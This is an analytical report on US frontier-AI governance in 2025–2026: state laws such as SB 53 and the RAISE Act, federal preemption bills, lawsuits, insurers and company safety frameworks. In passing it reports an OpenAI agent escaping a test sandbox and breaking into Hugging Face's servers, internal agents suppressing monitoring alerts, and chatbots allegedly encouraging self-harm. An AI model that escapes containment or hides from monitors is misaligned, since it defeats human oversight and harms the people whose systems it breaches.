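The controls on agencies' own AI are the best evidence that requirements survive when a statute backs them. The administration kept these controls a year before anyone outside Anthropic had seen Mythos, so Mythos cannot explain the decision, and it cited the statutes that required it to issue guidance. Those statutes cannot explain everything it kept, such as independent review, but agencies have their own reasons to avoid buying AI that does not work.

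Testing before release has a more mixed history. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived 2025 even though no law supported them and the public was not alarmed, so the practice lasted for reasons other than the new danger. That danger does seem to explain why testing expanded. Within about two months of the Mythos preview, CAISI had agreements with three more companies, and the president had signed an order he had backed away from in May. Testing might have expanded somewhat anyway, since the 2025 Action Plan had already given CAISI a role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. But nothing in that plan would have led many people to expect the government to stop a model's release.

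The government could also respond to the alarm more easily because it already had a testing institute. When it needed somebody to examine Fable, CAISI had dealt with Anthropic for nearly two years and had staff who knew how to test safeguards. If the department had closed the institute in January 2025, officials would have had to find those people during a dispute.

The clearest loss is the duty to report training runs. Even in June 2026, when the White House was most worried, it asked for early access to models that were nearly ready but did not restore this duty. Officials could have learned from the reports months earlier that a much more capable model was coming.

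Demand that comes from a scare may fade with it, and Trump or a successor could revoke Executive Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. For now, demand is still growing. At the end of September 2026, after an AI-driven hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the commitment calls for independent audits, internal controls that monitor what models can do, and a board committee to review progress. These terms go well beyond cyber testing. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

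## State frontier-AI laws and the attempt to override them

Unlike the White House commitment, state law can bind AI developers. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No president can revoke either law, but the Trump administration and some members of Congress have been looking for other ways to displace such laws.

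### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, reprinted in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was also the main threshold in Biden's revoked order. The count includes later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

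A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

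With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Normally every three months, it must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. These requirements replace part of the reporting that the federal government lost when Trump revoked Biden's order, though developers do not have to report their training runs.

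Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework. The law does not specify which tests to run or how dangerous a model may be when released. A developer that violates its framework breaks the law, but it can weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater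 risk of catastrophe.

This definition excludes many incidents, possibly including one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, the break-in would be reportable as a critical safety incident only if it met the conditions about deception.

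SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing these risks when those employees have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

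Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and far less for the leading companies. Caterpillar paid much larger penalties under its diesel decree and still sold the engines.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final law dropped independent audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts and lowered the fines (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amended text repeats much of SB 53 word for word (New York State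 Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework | Published, followed and reviewed every year | The same, but described "in detail" |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
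| Whistleblowers | Protected if they manage these risks | No provision |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private lawsuits | Only by employees over retaliation | None under the act |

New York's law may be easier to enforce. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements without new legislation. Large developers must share the office's costs, so a budget cut is less likely to end its work. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

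### One model for the whole country

A state's frontier-AI law can affect products sold in other states, whereas Florida's wind code strengthens houses only in Florida. Training a frontier model is so expensive that developers rarely build a separate one for a single state. If a company tests a model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it in California, it has usually tested the same model it sells in Ohio. Anyone can read the published framework and risk summaries online. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their headquarters in California, so they could not easily escape the law by withdrawing their products from the state.

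Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York copied much of SB 53, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

State law has less national effect on features that a company can switch off by location. A developer could block an image tool in one state and leave it running elsewhere, but a safety test of a model applies wherever the model is used. A president cannot repeal SB 53, but California's legislature can, and AI companies can lobby it to do so, just as home builders lobbied for building-code freezes in several states.

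### Enforcement so far

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, saying that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group could not. No penalty under the law is publicly known.

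California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November 2026, calling it a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

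SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a subject close to that of the complaint about deceptive promises. But the older nuisance law may turn out to be more powerful. The attorney general can obtain only a modest fine under SB 53, while in the nuisance case he is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up profits.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are reporting incidents, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymised summaries of them every year, starting in 2027. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which seems closer to the legal definition of an incident than the Hugging Face break-in does.

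### The order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president's order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so this one applied indirect pressure. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to displace state laws, and called for a legislative proposal to Congress. The order did not stop New York from legislating, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

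The best-known court case concerned a different kind of law, a 2024 Colorado act requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general on constitutional grounds on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department then intervened as a party on xAI's side.

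That spring, Colorado's legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement was still suspended in October because of the suit, while the state prepared detailed rules (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). A federal proposal in July still singled out the old act, which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

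The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the repeal. Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses complained. Companies were due to comply from 30 June 2026, so the requirement, like the federal chemical audits of 2017, disappeared before anyone had to meet it. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which gave its opponents much less time.

In August 2026 the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither the Colorado act nor the Minnesota ban deals with catastrophic risk, so these cases are only an indirect test of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

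A closer test is xAI's separate suit against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and forces it to disclose trade secrets in violation of the Fifth. A developer could make both arguments against SB 53, but the trade-secret argument would be weaker because SB 53 lets companies remove secrets from the documents they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue over AB 2013 and have published their summaries.

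### What the federal bills would replace

Unlike the president, Congress can preempt state law, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from that year's tax and spending bill. The main proposals of 2026 combine limits on state law with federal safety duties.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires, and it uses the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, so a company that ignored a duty for 90 days could owe $90 million. California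 might treat the same failure as a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

The draft would require twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires outside audits. The draft would also establish CAISI in statute.

In return, states would be barred for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use and deploy them. Trahan's office said the draft would displace AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarks. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call found no distinction in the draft between that and preemption. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

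On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill cosponsored by Trahan. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from the June draft. It keeps the independent audits, incident reports and risk frameworks, and varies duties by the developer's size. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

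The Senate talks went further on safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on negotiations between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, a power that neither state law gives officials. The company could challenge that decision in federal court.

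The Senate bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September, so it was unclear which laws the bill would override or for how long. They were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

Proposals in the House in November would instead make the federal standard a minimum and keep stronger state laws. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if Congress chose a longer one, and no state would have to replace a working duty with an untested one. Companies would gain less, since they would still have to follow each state's additions.

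### Fifty laws or one

The case for a single national law is strongest for models themselves. If one state required a safeguard that another prohibited, a developer would have to build two versions to comply with both. Even without such a conflict, 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and forms would take up time that people could spend on safety, and would burden small developers most. If California's rules determine how companies build models for the whole country, people in Texas also have to live with decisions by legislators they cannot vote out. According to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Anthropic, an early supporter of SB 53, says it would prefer a consistent federal approach.

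The state frontier laws are fairly similar so far. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment brought New York closer to California and could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours should meet both states' ordinary deadlines, though it has to send the report to two offices. State laws on the use of AI vary much more, from Colorado's rules on automated decisions to Minnesota's ban on fake nude images. The June draft would have displaced the more uniform laws on development and left the laws on use in place. Its supporters could reply that the time to act is before states diverge, because conflicting rules on development would do the most damage.

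Opponents fear that Congress would replace duties that already work with weaker ones. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. States would be unable to respond to a new danger in model development for three years, which is a long time in AI.

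A federal duty may also go unenforced. A future Congress could cut the AI penalties to zero, as Congress did with fuel-economy fines in 2025. The June draft partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, so a president could not end enforcement just by telling federal lawyers to stop. The Senate's power to block models would depend much more on whoever was in office.

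The three-year limit helps the states. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", so a federal law would suspend it without repealing it. If Congress passed the June draft at the start of 2027, California's duties would return at the start of 2030, about a year after the next president takes office. The state would still have to rebuild its enforcement, and companies would probably ask Congress to extend the override. If the federal duties also expired, and California had repealed SB 53 in the meantime, developers could be left with neither federal nor state duties, much as chemical plants lost their security programme in 2023.

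SB 53 also offers a way to avoid duplicate reporting without preemption. California can designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but failing to follow it then breaks California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable this way. If a later administration weakened the guidance too far, California would have to withdraw the designation, and the state's own 15-day deadline would apply again. New York's law has a similar clause, though developers must also send the state copies of their federal reports. These clauses cover only incident reports, so they would not settle disagreements over frameworks or audits.

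### After the midterm elections

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections probably makes broad preemption harder to pass. House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release, although Trahan had helped write it. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so Democrats are unlikely to get a law that adds federal duties without limiting state law. A compromise would probably have to include some limit on state law and stronger federal duties than those in the June draft.

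Bills that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January. From then on, large developers will be paying for the state's new office and preparing to report incidents within 72 hours, so a federal law would have to displace working systems in both New York and California.

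## Lawsuits, insurers and voluntary standards for AI

Congress could suspend the California and New York laws with a single act. Injury lawsuits, insurance terms and companies' own promises do not depend on those laws or on a president's approval. Of these, lawsuits seem to have changed AI products the most, mainly by pushing chatbot companies to protect children. Insurers and standards bodies have influenced some firms that sell or use AI, but neither is publicly known to have made a frontier developer run a safety test it would otherwise have skipped.

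### The suits over children and chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had invested in the company. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) traces this case and similar ones through the court dockets.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product. Whether it is a product matters because product-liability law often lets an injured person recover damages for a defective design without proving that the maker was careless. Courts developed that law for physical goods and have been reluctant to apply it to words and ideas.

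In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. On this reasoning, a plaintiff has a better chance when suing over a missing safeguard than over what a chatbot said.

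No appeals court reviewed the decision. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the case ended that October along with three other families' suits against the company. The terms are not on the docket, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include safety measures. By late October, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

Character.AI and OpenAI made visible safety changes while lawsuits against them were pending. Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and a month later the company introduced parental controls that can alert a parent to signs of acute distress. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes, but they were probably not the only cause, because regulators were also questioning both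 companies and California was passing a law on companion chatbots.

Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI over conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that the company has since added safety measures and that he could not reproduce the behaviour. Some of these measures may be working, but one journalist's attempt is a weak test.

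### A defendant without funds

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits.

Filing for bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company. Anyone with an unpaid claim must share what is left with the other creditors, and a buyer can usually take the assets free of older claims. The families who had already settled may have been better protected, since Google was also a party and could afford to pay.

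Two days after Character.AI's bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). If the states are right, two years of litigation produced a safeguard that the next owner could remove without a judge's approval.

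The states also opposed the sale of users' private chats. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In early December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval, and said under-18s' accounts and data would not go to the buyer. This exclusion protects minors' existing records but does not by itself stop the new owner from admitting children again.

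Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) uses the case to argue that a statute should impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. Such a statute would bind whoever owned the service, though a legislature could later weaken it.

### What the states want from OpenAI

OpenAI has much more money, and it now faces a larger group of plaintiffs. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and long passages of text but are in separate state courts. Four more private injury suits were filed the same day in San Francisco, where California's courts are already handling many such cases together.

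The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Their complaints address technical practice more directly than the Character.AI suits did, because they allege that the company released one model after another with too little safety testing. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

Florida has gone furthest, asking in September for a temporary order to halt the development of OpenAI's models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Moen had found no ruling in any of the state suits by late October.

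Meta's August 2026 settlement over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook shows what such suits can produce. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes an agreement with 52 attorneys general worth up to $17.1 billion. Within a year, Meta must be able to distinguish children, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. An independent auditor acceptable to both sides will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents, and can report problems directly to the states.

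About $5 billion of the settlement, and some of the stricter limits on teenagers, depend on Meta's competitors TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar duties. The states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may not learn what the auditor finds. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the deal needed a court to enter it as a consent judgment, which would give it the same kind of protection as the diesel decrees. The settlement covers social media, and no comparable judgment is known to require a frontier developer to test its models.

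Federal orders have covered narrower matters. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to sell an AI marketing service that listened to people's conversations (FTC, 2026). The orders concern honest advertising and do not require safety testing.

An FTC consent order can also be easier to undo than a court's decree, because the commission issues the order itself and can reopen it without a judge's approval. In December 2024 the commission barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the commission set the order aside, citing President Trump's AI Action Plan.

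### A safety framework as evidence

A plaintiff could use a developer's published safety framework as evidence of negligence. Suppose the framework promises that outside experts will test each new model for its ability to attack industrial control systems. The developer skips the test to meet a launch date, and a criminal uses the model to shut down a water plant. To prove negligence, the plant's owner must show that the developer fell below the standard of care. The framework helps because the developer itself had described the test as a sensible precaution. If the developer's rivals all ran a similar test, the owner could also argue that testing had become normal practice.

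Many American courts let a jury hear about a company's own safety rules but do not treat a breach of them as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish firms for setting themselves high standards. Even so, a cautious lawyer may advise an AI developer to promise less or use vaguer wording. Liability could therefore make developers' safety frameworks both more binding and less useful.

A developer could be liable for skipping the test even if the whole industry skipped it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most owners did not yet supply them. The jury in the Osorio table-saw case likewise found a manufacturer liable for leaving out a safety device that none of its major rivals used.

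Causation is probably the harder problem. In the invented example, the developer would say that the criminal chose to attack, that he could have found the same method elsewhere, and that the model might have passed the test anyway. OpenAI has made a related argument in the suit by the 16-year-old's parents, saying that he misused ChatGPT and that it repeatedly directed him to seek help.

A lawsuit also comes after the harm. No developer could pay for $500 billion of damage caused by its AI system, so the threat of liability gives a company little extra reason to prevent a disaster whose damage would far exceed its assets. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting juries award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, and requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Both proposals would probably require judges or legislators to change the law.

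Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit on 12 November 2026 without waiting for a disaster, according to Claims Journal. They asked a San Francisco court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers.

The nonprofits do not have to prove that a model injured a particular person, but California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's supreme court has allowed an organisation to meet that test by spending its own resources to counter an unlawful practice, which may help the nonprofits. A judge would still have to decide which models count as too advanced, and may well think legislators should decide that instead.

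### What insurers exclude and what they cover

If developers expect to pay for injuries, they have a reason to buy insurance, and the insurer then has a reason to check their work. Since 2025, however, many insurers have been trying to avoid the risk.

The Insurance Services Office, which grades towns on their building codes, also writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Its parent company, Verisk, issued optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. These were available to insurers from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion of any use of AI for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

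In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

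An insurance exclusion does not require firms to run tests. A firm that loses its cover may become more careful because it now bears the loss itself, but the insurer no longer questions or inspects it.

Specialist policies are filling part of the gap, and their sellers do examine the technology. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and it checks how well each system works before insuring it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment.

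The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, ties insurance to certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. To be certified, a firm that sells AI agents must follow the standard and let outside testers try to make the agents leak data, give harmful answers or take actions they should not. The testers repeat the tests because an update can change the model. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained insurance this way. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to Alabama's discounts for certified roofs, but it covers the ordinary failures of business products, not the catastrophic risks that frontier frameworks address.

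The largest developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A company that insures itself still has an incentive to avoid losses, but it has no outside insurer to inspect it and threaten to cancel its policy.

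### Can insurers act as regulators?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). They argue that insurers often make customers more careful, although people usually worry that customers will be careless if somebody else pays for their accidents. Insurers collect data on what causes losses, charge careless customers more, require precautions and refuse the worst risks. They may do this better than an agency, since they lose money when they misjudge a danger. Boiler insurers fit this account well.

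Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurance will make AI companies safer, because it worked poorly for computer security. Cyber insurers often relied on short questionnaires and competed for customers by demanding less of them, although many people had expected insurance to make companies improve their defences. Insurers also had little reliable evidence about which defences prevented losses.

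Part of the problem was that insurers could not learn from breaches. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that companies commonly had lawyers direct the investigation of a breach so that its findings would stay confidential in court. Investigators then avoided writing down what had gone wrong. AI developers facing injury suits would have the same reason to keep quiet, so lawsuits could make insurance less effective.

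The record of cyber insurance improved after ransomware became expensive. From about 2020, many insurers began requiring precautions such as a second proof of identity at login. They had learned what to ask for from heavy and repeated losses. The same could happen with faulty AI customer-service agents, which will produce many small claims.

Insurers cannot learn about catastrophes from past claims. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected loss is $500 million a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and insurers have no claims history to help them determine which figure is right. Developers also replace their models every few months, so last year's record may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

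Coverage limits weaken the incentive further. If a policy pays at most $300 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $300 million accident as from a $500 billion one. If the larger disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the insurer's expected loss from it is only $300,000 a year, which would not pay for much testing.

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry insurance and limits their total liability. Insurers pool the risk and inspect the plants, and the operators share much of any larger loss. A scheme like this could give AI insurers more influence, but it would still depend on politics because Congress would have to create it.

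### Certificates and an industry club

An organisation can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, without any government's involvement. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibility and audit itself. Outside auditors can then certify the organisation for three years, with yearly checks.

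Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, and Amazon's cloud business was certified shortly before. A customer that demands the certificate gives a company a reason to keep its procedures whoever is in office. But the standard covers how an organisation manages risk. Unlike the boiler code, which specifies how thick the steel must be, it does not specify which dangerous abilities to test for or when a model is too dangerous to release. A developer could therefore hold the certificate without testing whether its model can help with biological weapons.

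States could strengthen voluntary standards by giving legal protection to companies that follow them. Colorado's original AI act would have given companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or the federal risk framework a partial defence if the state sued them, but Colorado repealed it before it took effect.

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a standards committee for frontier models. OpenAI started it with other leading laboratories in 2023 (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes it as a nonprofit that develops a shared understanding of threats and good practice. Its members have also agreed to share information about weaknesses and dangerous capabilities.

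The forum's guidance could matter in court, because the leading developers wrote it together and it is therefore good evidence of what a reasonable developer does. But the forum does not certify anyone, and its members would have to follow any strict rule themselves. Table-saw makers had the same conflict of interest when they voted on the blade-stopping requirement.

### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards.

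Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

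The argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a company's promise to pause is worth little if it lapses once pausing would hurt its business.

Critics felt misled, and the change damaged Anthropic's reputation, but nobody could make the company restore its promise. One critic wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now saw no value in any laboratory's promises. In November the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited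 the change.

Trump had been president for 13 months by then, so a change of government doesn't explain the decision. But Anthropic might have kept the promise if the law had required its rivals to do the same. Cummins could defend the diesel deadline in 2002 partly because the decrees bound nearly all of its competitors.

Anthropic did not abandon the rest of the policy. The new version calls for published risk reports and sets out how outsiders will review them. The policy has also kept changing, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Frequent revision lets a company correct mistakes, but it makes the policy a poor guide to what the company will do in two years.

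### A promise kept, for a time

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can affect a developer's decisions. The company's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached that level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as the framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described further work on monitoring and security. By then Astra's training had been paused for more than two weeks and the company's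 largest training run was also on hold, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

The pause was expensive, and no court, insurer or agency is known to have ordered it. OpenAI paused partly because of the framework and partly because one of its agents had just broken into Hugging Face's servers. Its researchers took about a week to notice the break-in. OpenAI already had a tool that could have detected the agent's intentions, but had not used it in that test because the company underestimated the system. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that some of the new safeguards went beyond what the framework required.

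The delay was also fairly short, since people outside the company were using the finished model by October. The framework lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing their decisions. Pachocki said OpenAI would revise the framework and planned to involve outside organisations.
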